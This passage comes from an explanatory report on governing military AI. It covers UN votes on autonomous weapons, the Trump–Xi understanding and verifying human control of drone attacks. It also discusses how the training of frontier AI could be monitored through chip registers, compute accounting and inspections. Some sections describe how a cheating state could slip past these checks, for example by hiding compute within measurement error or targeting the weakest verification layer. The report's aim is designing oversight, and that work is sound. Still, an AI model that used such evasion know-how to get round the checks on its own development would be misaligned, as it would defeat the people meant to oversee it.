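Members of the convention can bypass the veto. If 65 of them agree to a written proposal, the UN must convene a negotiating conference, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that 70 members already support negotiations. These members could start them without Russia's consent, though a treaty that the major powers refuse to join would have its own problems.

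### Votes at the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so its votes better show how many governments want rules. The Assembly has considered a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes on it before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
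|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report from the UN secretary-general |
| December 2024, full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| November 2025, First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the Geneva experts' text, with a view to later negotiations |
| October 2026, First Committee | 163 | 5 | Not reported | Negotiations on an instrument |

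The first two results come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), and the third from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Totals for the committee and the full Assembly are not strictly comparable. In 2023, for instance, the committee had approved the resolution by 164 to five, with eight abstentions. But support stayed high even as the request escalated from a report to negotiations.

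The opposition has changed more than the vote totals suggest. In 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution in committee and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia argued that the resolution undermined the talks in Geneva, where Russia has a veto. The United States did not oppose that resolution, though Human Rights Watch says it vigorously resisted a mandate for treaty negotiations in 2024. By October 2026, the United States was voting against the resolution itself, alongside Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

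These resolutions don't bind anyone. They may build the kind of stigma that kept some governments from using landmines, but a vote of 163 to five gives an army little reason to expect restraint from an enemy that voted against.

### The understanding between Trump and Xi

In September 2026 Xi visited Washington and called for AI to remain "always under human control". Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed China agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) quotes both men, as well as Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who expected at most a hotline and thought its value would depend on who staffed it.

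The United States and China did agree to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents, according to a White House fact sheet described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House did not specify what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other. Still, each government only has to answer when the other calls, and both would benefit if the channel prevented a false alarm from starting a fight.

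The military understanding came two months later, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American account comes from a single interview Bessent gave CNBC the next day. Bloomberg's report, published in Mint as *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and the Reuters report in The Straits Times both rely on that interview, so they don't confirm each other.

Bessent described the understanding in different ways. In one sentence, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

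The last version is by far the narrowest. If a general orders an attack and a thousand drones then pick their own targets, the attack complies because a human was involved in launching the operation. A small strike might not be covered at all because it isn't "major". Under the first version, someone would have to take part in each targeting decision. Without a written text, neither government can show which version it accepted.

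China's published account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it, because it refers only to human control of AI in general. Xi had used almost the same words in Washington in September, before anyone claimed there was a military agreement.

Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" lends a little support to the understanding, but the White House did not answer a request for comment before publication, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Trump also said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but that he did not want rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". When VOA covered the subject again the following week, the evidence for the understanding was still Bessent's interview.

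The two governments kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent's claim that the military understanding is separate from this competition is plausible because the promise requires so little, but that separation also means the promise gives China no assurance about how quickly the United States will automate its forces.

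### What armies are doing

For decades, navies have had autonomous guns that can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without an operator's approval. These guns cause little dispute because they fire at missiles, close to the ship, with a sailor ready to switch them off. Critics worry more about weapons that search for people or vehicles over a wide area.

Ukraine and Russia have used enormous numbers of drones. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. But most drones in the war have had human pilots, so this figure doesn't measure autonomy. Some now have software that follows a target after the pilot has chosen it, so the drone can finish its attack if the enemy jams the radio link. If a person chose the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon system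 in the strict sense.

Claims that fully autonomous weapons have attacked people are harder to verify. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya reported that fighters there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not show that a drone had chosen and killed a person on its own, and the manufacturer said an operator had to authorise any attack. The Associated Press cites activists as saying that drones that strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but have not spread widely. Campaigners also say armies have tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza.

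There is better evidence about AI that recommends targets. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. Even if the officers' account is correct, people approved the strikes, as they did the missile strike that hit the school in Minab.

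Human control doesn't guarantee lawful conduct either. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone crews had deliberately attacked civilians around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, and classified the killings as crimes against humanity. The pilots could see their victims on live video. The way they controlled the drones would have met a rule requiring a human in the decision, though the laws of war clearly forbade the attacks.

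The United States is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems throughout the armed forces, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). For the next year an interim effort called Project Agincourt will bring together soldiers, engineers and companies to develop weapons faster and test systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

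Hegseth justified the plan by saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He was talking about buying weapons, but the legal and safety reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires also take time, so the plan could put pressure on them. The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so the plan doesn't violate it. The plan also doesn't violate the understanding with Xi, if that understanding covers only the launch of major operations. In June, before Hegseth's announcement, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability in the US military, but Congress has not passed them.

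### A supplier's limits

Private companies can also set rules for an army by refusing to sell it AI for certain uses. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on using the models for any lawful purpose. It said it had no intention of doing what Anthropic prohibited, but that a supplier should not decide how the military operates.

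Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Within hours of Trump's order, its rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the order and the designation in court.

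OpenAI said its agreement protected similar principles. But the contract language it published barred its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit depends largely on Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon can change. Anthropic's version would have applied even if the Pentagon had changed it.

Unlike treaty inspectors, a supplier can train a model to refuse certain tasks and can stop providing updates or technical support. These powers matter most when the army has no good substitute. In this case the government had other suppliers and was willing to punish the one that resisted. The dispute shows that a company can keep its product out of a particular use if it accepts the punishment, but there is no public evidence that the company made the Pentagon give up a weapon. A supplier's limits also don't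 restrain a rival's army, which buys its AI elsewhere.

### Has any rule changed what a state does?

The rules on military AI are so permissive that many of the practices that alarm campaigners don't break them.

| Rule | What would break it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | An unlawful attack, with or without AI | Armies have broken them repeatedly, but AI's role is often unclear |
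| Directive 3000.09 | Giving troops a weapon that needs senior approval without that approval or a waiver | No confirmed breach, but outsiders can't see the reviews |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Skipping promised steps such as testing or legal review | No confirmed breach, and no agreed way to find one |
| 2024 statement on nuclear use | Letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons | No known breach |
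| Trump–Xi understanding | On the narrowest version, launching a major operation with no human involved | No known breach, and too recent to judge |

The laws of war are the only rules in the table that states have clearly broken. They are also the only ones that require much of them, since a commander may have to give up an attack that would help to win a battle. Both governments have probably acted in line with the nuclear statement, but it would be surprising if either had wanted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Like the ban on blinding lasers, the statement forbids something of little use to the states that accepted it.

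Directive 3000.09 is the rule most likely to have changed how a military behaves. It gives officials a procedure to follow and makes senior officials accountable for what they approve, as domestic rules did for American missile defence tests. It may have led engineers to redesign or abandon a weapon before it reached reviewers. No public case shows that the Pentagon gave up an autonomous weapon it wanted because of the directive, but this proves little because the decisions are secret.

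The limited spread of fully autonomous weapons is also weak evidence that rules or norms restrain armies. Commanders may be holding back because of the law or public disapproval, but they may just as easily distrust software that can misidentify a tractor as a tank. Radio jamming gives them a growing reason to automate. If reliable systems become cheap and armies still refuse to use them, that will be stronger evidence of a norm.

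Governments' resistance to these rules may reveal more about whether the rules restrain them. Russia and the United States spent a week in Geneva avoiding a binding treaty. If signing had no consequences, they could have accepted one and ignored it later. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weakened agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Those governments may fear that a treaty would restrict their own lawyers and officers, or that they would lose support abroad if they broke it. They may also simply dislike being told what to do by states that don't make the weapons. If they are resisting even partly out of fear of those consequences, a binding rule would restrain them somewhat, which gives them a reason to keep refusing it.

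## Can anyone check whether an army keeps to a rule on AI weapons?

If the Geneva talks produce a binding rule, every army that accepts it will want to know whether its rivals are keeping it. The US commission on AI said that arms control of AI weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024), a physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, quotes this assessment and partly agrees. He thinks inspectors can't tell in advance whether a drone can attack on its own, but that they could check afterwards whether a person controlled a particular attack.

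### Why inspectors can't just count

Inspectors can check a limit on missiles by counting them. It is harder to check a ban on autonomous drones, because the same drone can be remotely piloted or autonomous depending on its software, which can be changed after the inspectors leave. Many remotely piloted weapons already have the sensors and computers that an autonomous one needs. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) says that if a weapon already finds and tracks targets for its operator, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Gubrud and Altmann wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on military robots.

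Inspectors could ask to read the software, but armies would probably refuse, and an update could change the software the day after an inspection. Lamberth and Scharre suggest two remedies. Devices on each weapon could alert inspectors to any change in its software, but armies also update software for innocent reasons, and an update on the eve of a war could look like a violation. Alternatively, engineers could put the permitted code on a chip that nobody can rewrite. Inspectors would then have to make sure nobody had swapped the chip or added a second computer.

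### How inspectors told two missiles apart

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had a similar problem telling the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The same factory had made both missiles, according to The Moscow Times (2012), and Soviet crews launched both from trucks. The SS-25 sat inside a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that some of these canisters might contain an SS-20.

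The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the solution:

1. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited an SS-20 base and an SS-25 base and measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
2. At later inspections of converted SS-20 bases, the team measured neutrons from outside each canister while the escorts watched.
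3. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the Americans accepted that the missile was a permitted one. Otherwise the Soviet side had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the team could choose one canister at random for the Soviet side to open.

The readings could distinguish the SS-20's three warheads from the SS-25's single one, but they revealed little else about the missile. A drone whose software can attack without permission gives off no comparable signal. Fujimoto and Benz consider whether inspectors could instead use interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network is doing by examining its internals. They conclude that its methods can't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Even if they could, the evidence would apply only to the version of the software that inspectors examined.

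Physical limits can also cause disputes. When the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, Russia denied that its missile could fly far enough to be prohibited. But the two sides were at least arguing about a physical object. The Moscow Times opinion article *Russia Denies It Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* (2024) proposed that Russia exhibit the missile and explain its characteristics.

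### What inspectors could examine instead

A treaty could limit features that are hard to hide or change, such as a drone's size, range or payload. Altmann says a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easiest to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings. But he thinks it is too late for that ban, since around 40 countries already have armed drones.

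The lack of a control link might also suggest autonomy, since nobody can approve a target after launch if the drone can't receive commands. But an ordinary cruise missile may have no link either, because a person chose its target beforehand. And a link doesn't prove human control, since the software could take over when the signal drops.

Inspectors could compare the number of drones with the number of control consoles. Thousands of drones and a handful of consoles would raise suspicion that the drones can operate without pilots, although one pilot can fly many single-use drones one after another.

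Records of testing and training may be more revealing. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing in its autonomous mode, and that an army would struggle to hide tests on a large scale. But engineers have to train software to recognise a tank whether the software will alert an operator or attack on its own, so the training records could look much the same in both cases. Engineers could also test the final decision to attack in a simulator instead of in the field.

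Nuclear inspections give some idea of how well this approach might work. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early safeguards focused on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Even so, all the weapons programmes involved were discovered or abandoned before they produced a nuclear weapon. A team writing drone software needs far less space and equipment than a nuclear programme, so inspectors would have fewer chances to find it.

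### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks instead of weapons. Armies would register their remotely operated weapons with a treaty organisation and keep a record of every attack. With Altmann's later refinements, the scheme works like this:

1. The control console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The army keeps the recording.
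2. A computer runs the recording through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, or fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, but changing even one bit produces a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the fingerprint.
3. A "glass box" at the console stores the fingerprint and the time of the command to attack. Its hardware and software are public, so both sides can examine the design.
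4. The console sends the fingerprint and time to another glass box on the weapon. This box also records when the weapon fired and stores a fingerprint of the weapon's own data.
5. Inspectors regularly collect the fingerprints, but not the recordings.
6. Months later, the inspectors ask for the recording of a particular attack. They run it through the same hash function and compare the result with the fingerprint they already have.

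If the army edits the video to hide the moment when software chose the target, the edited file will have a different fingerprint. The inspectors have a copy of the original one, so the army can't change it. Making a false video that matches the original fingerprint isn't practical, because SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, or about 1 followed by 77 zeros.

A match shows that nobody has altered the recording since the computer made the fingerprint, but an army could have staged the recording by filming someone pressing a button while software made the real decision. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command. The glass boxes make fraud harder, because the command must come before the shot and the weapon must have received the console's fingerprint.

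Single-use drones complicate the scheme because they destroy their glass boxes when they explode. Altmann suggests that they send their data to the control station first. But the drones that most need autonomy fly where the enemy is jamming radio signals, so the data might never arrive.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armies already routinely record remote attacks. He says researchers still need to develop the system, test it in simulations and study how armies might cheat. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) also favours checks after an attack, drawing on drone forensics.

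Inspectors could investigate attacks chosen at random or those that look suspicious. Altmann thinks they should suspect an attack if weapons react faster than people could, or if a swarm splits into more independent groups than operators could plausibly control. These signs are useful but not proof, because a swarm might be following instructions that people prepared before launch, and an autonomous weapon could wait a few seconds to look as if a person were deciding.

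### What inspections give away

Rivals often refuse inspections even when they would benefit from a limit on weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors need to see enough to deter cheating, but what they see may also help a rival defeat the inspected state.

In their model, one state offers another concessions in return for not arming. The second state won't cheat in secret if:

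δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

As in the repeated game, δ is the weight a state gives to the next period. λ is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects work that has not yet succeeded. The work costs k. G is how much better off a cheating state is with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished, and S is the total value the two states would lose if the deal collapsed.

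Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 2, G is 7 and k is 0.5. If secret work has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, inspectors must have at least a 28 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 30 per cent, they need at least a 67 per cent chance. Inspectors therefore need to monitor more closely when cheating can succeed faster, which makes it harder to enforce a rule that an army can break by installing software. The model also assumes that everyone learns immediately when the secret work succeeds. But an army might hide an autonomous mode until a war, which would make the problem worse.

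A state will limit inspectors' access because what they see could help a rival. It would refuse inspections that gave the rival such an advantage that the rival would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if inspectors can see enough to deter cheating without giving a rival that much of an advantage.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. Between the world wars, for example, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were. During the INF talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides settled for narrower inspections.

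Their most striking case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Recordings of his meetings show officials worrying that inspections would threaten the regime's security. Their fear was reasonable, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman believe that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. That claim is harder to establish than Saddam's fear, because nobody knows how the United States would have responded if he had given inspectors full access.

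The problem could be especially severe when inspectors examine targeting software. Someone who studied the code might learn which shapes the software recognises as a tank, how certain an identification must be before it attacks, and what sort of decoy would fool it. The same weakness could affect every drone that runs the software. Removing the sensitive parts before an inspection might not help, because they might contain the forbidden function.

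Altmann's records expose much less. A thief would learn nothing useful from the fingerprints, and armies would hand over recordings only after the recordings had lost their immediate military value. But a year-old video could show how well a drone's camera works at night, and the army might still be using that camera.

A neutral inspectorate could see the evidence and report only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep their secrets. The infiltration of the Iraq inspections makes that trust harder to establish. Lamberth and Scharre hope that future techniques will let inspectors verify how software behaves without seeing private information. An article in War on the Rocks warns that solving one problem in verifying AI can worsen another, because better analysis detects more violations but also extracts more secrets from the same evidence.

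### Checking a rule on human approval

If two armies agree that a person must approve each attack, they first have to decide what approval means. Gubrud and Altmann complain that the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive left this unclear. An operator might have to place a cursor over each target, or might only have to say "go" when the machine presents a group of them. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. Inspectors could check whether someone pressed a button much more easily than whether that person had enough information.

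With Altmann's system in place, inspectors would have different evidence at each stage:

| Stage | What inspectors could see | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | Registered weapons, working glass boxes and exercises with human operators | Whether the army has hidden weapons or another version of the software |
| During an attack | Little directly, though witnesses might report unusual speed or coordination | Whether anyone approved the target |
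| After an attack | An unaltered recording, the order of events and how long the operator took | Whether the army staged the recording, or the operator understood the target |

If a drone destroys a truck, the owner might say that no person approved the attack. Months later, inspectors might obtain a recording that matches its fingerprint and shows an operator selecting the truck and sending a command three seconds before the drone fired. Unless the army staged the recording, it complied with the rule. But if the operator looked at the truck for only two seconds, the inspectors might doubt that the approval meant much. The recording would at least give them evidence of this problem, which a promise of "human involvement" can conceal.

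Random checks could expose widespread rubber-stamping. If one recording in a hundred showed nobody at the controls, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such recording. But they can only sample attacks that have a record. If an army used an unregistered drone, there might be no fingerprint to compare and no proof of who owned it.

Missing records may be the hardest cases. Armies can lose records when consoles burn, radio links fail or troops retreat in a hurry. Inspectors who treat every missing record as a violation will accuse honest armies, but if they accept battle damage as an excuse, a dishonest army can destroy whatever would incriminate it. They could compare how often each army loses its records, but an army might lose more of them only because it was losing the war.

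Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who thought verification worked if a state could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator its benefit. This standard is less demanding than perfect detection. Inspectors could miss a few autonomous attacks as long as they found a fleet of autonomous weapons before it changed the course of a war. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme is better suited to investigating individual attacks than to giving this kind of warning. They rely on inspections and national intelligence to find large secret programmes.

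### Rules that need less checking

Inspectors could check some rules without reading any code. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all armed small drones, autonomous or not. Finding a single armed small drone would then prove a violation.

However, a broader ban is easier to check only because it makes armies give up more. Small armed drones are now central to the war in Ukraine, so the armies that use them would have strong reasons to refuse such a ban. Soldiers can also attach explosives to civilian drones, which makes it harder to separate banned drones from permitted ones. Similarly, governments could not agree to limit military aircraft between the world wars, partly because factories could quickly switch from making civilian aircraft to making bombers. A ban would be more practical for large weapons with no civilian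 equivalent, especially before armies come to depend on them.

Rivals could hardly check a rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but few governments would want to break it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a rule needs less monitoring when governments are less tempted to break it.

This argument works best for the final order to launch. Governments have more reason to use AI for the steps before it, such as sorting warnings and advising commanders. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American strategy that would connect nuclear command and communications to a wider military network in which AI helps organise and analyse information. If that AI mistook a harmless event for an attack, a president could order a nuclear strike because of that error and still comply with a rule that only humans may decide to launch.

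## Can the training of the most capable AI systems be checked?

Training a frontier AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, which run for months in large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling equipment. Inspectors therefore have something physical to find and count, as they did with missiles. A drone's software is harder to check because an army can change it overnight without any outward sign.

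*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the chips also come from very few companies. ASML makes all of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think no government could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too big and complex. Monitors at a handful of sites could therefore record nearly every new chip.

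In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for basing inspections on compute because electricity has countless other uses, and data and algorithms take up hardly any space. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for tracking chips by controlling the precursor chemicals used to make weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses this comparison and another with banks, which have to watch for suspicious customers. Cloud companies could do the same with people who rent chips, but that would miss organisations that run chips on their own premises.

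The same chips can be used to train a forbidden AI system, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. Inspectors who find a data centre therefore still have to establish what it is being used for, which they cannot do by looking at the chips.

### Declared and undeclared work

Under the approach that Baker and colleagues describe, governments and companies would first declare what large groups of chips they own and what work the chips have done. By "large", they mean thousands of high-end chips. Inspectors would then check four claims:

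1. The declared work happened as described. If a company says it trained a model on certain data, for example, it really did.
2. The declared work obeyed the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no hidden data centres, and no large collections of chips spread across many small sites.

If all four claims are true, nobody has used a large amount of compute to break the rules. But a careful cheat will target whichever claim inspectors check least well. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 per cent of the time. A government that knew this would build a hidden data centre and have a four-in-five chance of not being caught.

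These checks could support many rules besides a ban on training. Governments could agree to test every frontier model for its ability to help terrorists, or to leave weapons data out of training. To enforce either rule, inspectors would need to know which models, data and code an operator had used. The checks would not establish whether a rule was a good one. A limit on the size of training runs, for instance, may not prevent the abilities that worry people.

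### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose checking these claims in six largely independent ways, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all four claims, so one layer might catch a violation that another missed.

| Layer | What it could detect | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that differs from the declaration, using records that the chips sign | Inspectors may not trust the chips or their makers | Versions exist, but they are probably not secure enough |
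| Network taps | Data moving between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment next to the chips | Needs research and manufacturing |
| Analog sensors | Power use or other physical signals that the declared work can't explain | Readings are imprecise | Needs research and manufacturing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a willing employee knows about | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Could start soon |
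| Interviews with staff | Contradictions or accidental disclosures | People may lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind, even without the other side's cooperation | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings | Already in use |

The first layer relies on the AI chips themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could keep a signed record of every job, which inspectors could compare with the declarations. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data. An inspector could use this feature to test a model without being able to copy it.

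These features have a poor security record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in versions of such technology made by Intel and its rival AMD. Manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, so they might have to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would cost $120 billion.

Network taps and analog sensors avoid some of this difficulty because they are separate devices, which engineers can design for security and add to existing data centres. A tap copies a sample of the data that chips exchange, while an analog sensor measures a physical quantity, such as electric current. Inspectors could also test the declarations directly by re-running random parts of a training run on computers they trust. If the results don't match the declaration, it may be false.

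The other three layers depend on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a large project could be hard to keep secret. But a whistleblower might be under surveillance. Baker and colleagues suggest that employers regularly send many employees to an office that the inspectors protect, so that nobody stands out by going there.

Whistleblower programmes might work much better in some countries than in others. An engineer who expects a fair trial and a financial reward has more reason to speak than one who fears for their family. If the United States and China both ran such programmes, the United States might learn less from Chinese engineers than China would from American ones. AI could also make whistleblowing less effective by doing more of the research, leaving fewer people who know enough to report a violation.

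Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in all six layers, but they expect cheats to be able to get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress, including by trying to break the systems. They are optimistic because they found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, which is still far from having a working system. They interviewed 18 experts, but the paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

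Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion in an earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They say the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research, but they think governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. For example, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras there without waiting for secure chips to be developed.

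One of the more promising ideas relies on the fact that chips must exchange far more data to train a model together than to answer users' questions. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently join in one large training run. The inspectors would not need to see any code.

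### Comparing possible and declared output

Compute accounting compares the work a data centre could have done with the work its operator declares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Suppose inspectors want to know whether a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has broken this limit over 30 days.

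1. An H100 can do at most 990 trillion operations per second. The whole data centre could therefore do at most 2.57 × 10²⁵ in 30 days.
2. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Baker and colleagues report that operators commonly achieve about half the theoretical maximum in training, so the inspectors estimate the possible output at 1.28 × 10²⁵.
3. The operator declares jobs that add up to 1.20 × 10²⁵ operations. The inspectors re-run samples and find that the declarations are accurate.
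4. This leaves 8 × 10²³ operations unexplained, or about 6 per cent of the possible output.

The unexplained amount is slightly too small for a forbidden training run, which would take about 8 per cent of the month's output. But if the same gap appeared the next month, the total would be well over the limit. Over a year, an operator could reach 10²⁴ operations by diverting only 0.6 per cent of the data centre's output.

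Measurement errors could hide a discrepancy of this size. If the operator achieved 55 per cent of the maximum instead of 50, it could do 1.3 × 10²⁴ extra operations in the month without its records showing a discrepancy. If an honest operator achieved only 45 per cent, the same number of operations would seem to be unaccounted for, and inspectors might accuse it of cheating.

These errors would matter much less if the treaty set the limit at 10²⁶ operations. An operator that hid 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations a month would take more than six years to reach that limit. Compute accounting is therefore better at detecting the largest training runs than at enforcing a low limit. Inspectors could reduce the errors by measuring each chip separately or by checking whether its pattern of power use fits the declared job, but they would need many more sensors.

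### A treaty that relies on these checks

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. They want governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think companies are not on course to learn how to control it before building it. People could keep using existing AI models. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto major decisions.

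The draft treaty has different rules for different sizes of training run:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |

A lower limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Some developers had already exceeded even the main limit by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, for example. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous system.

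Each country would have 120 days to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility, or to declare its current location. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would oversee the destruction of broken chips so that nobody could pretend to scrap a working one.

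The 16-chip limit reinforces the limits on training by making large runs slow. At their theoretical maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴. At half that speed, the forbidden 10²⁴ run would take four years. Linking many small groups of chips would shorten that time, but the treaty also prohibits this.

At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features secure enough to replace this access. Their proposal also has to include Taiwan, which makes most of the chips but whose status China disputes. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a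 similar arrangement for chips.

The treaty would also restrict research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the checks. Developers of medium-sized models could use only approved techniques. Governments would look for forbidden research through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

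If a country broke the agreement, the others could begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then go as far as disrupting its AI project. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed outside. Because existing chips would remain intact, a country that expelled the inspectors might be able to start training quickly. Destroying the chips and chip factories could mean it would need a decade or more to start, but Scher and colleagues judged that most governments would find a treaty easier to accept if they could still use existing AI.

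They concede that there is no political will for the agreement. It would require Trump to let Chinese inspectors block American training runs.

### Protecting secrets from inspectors

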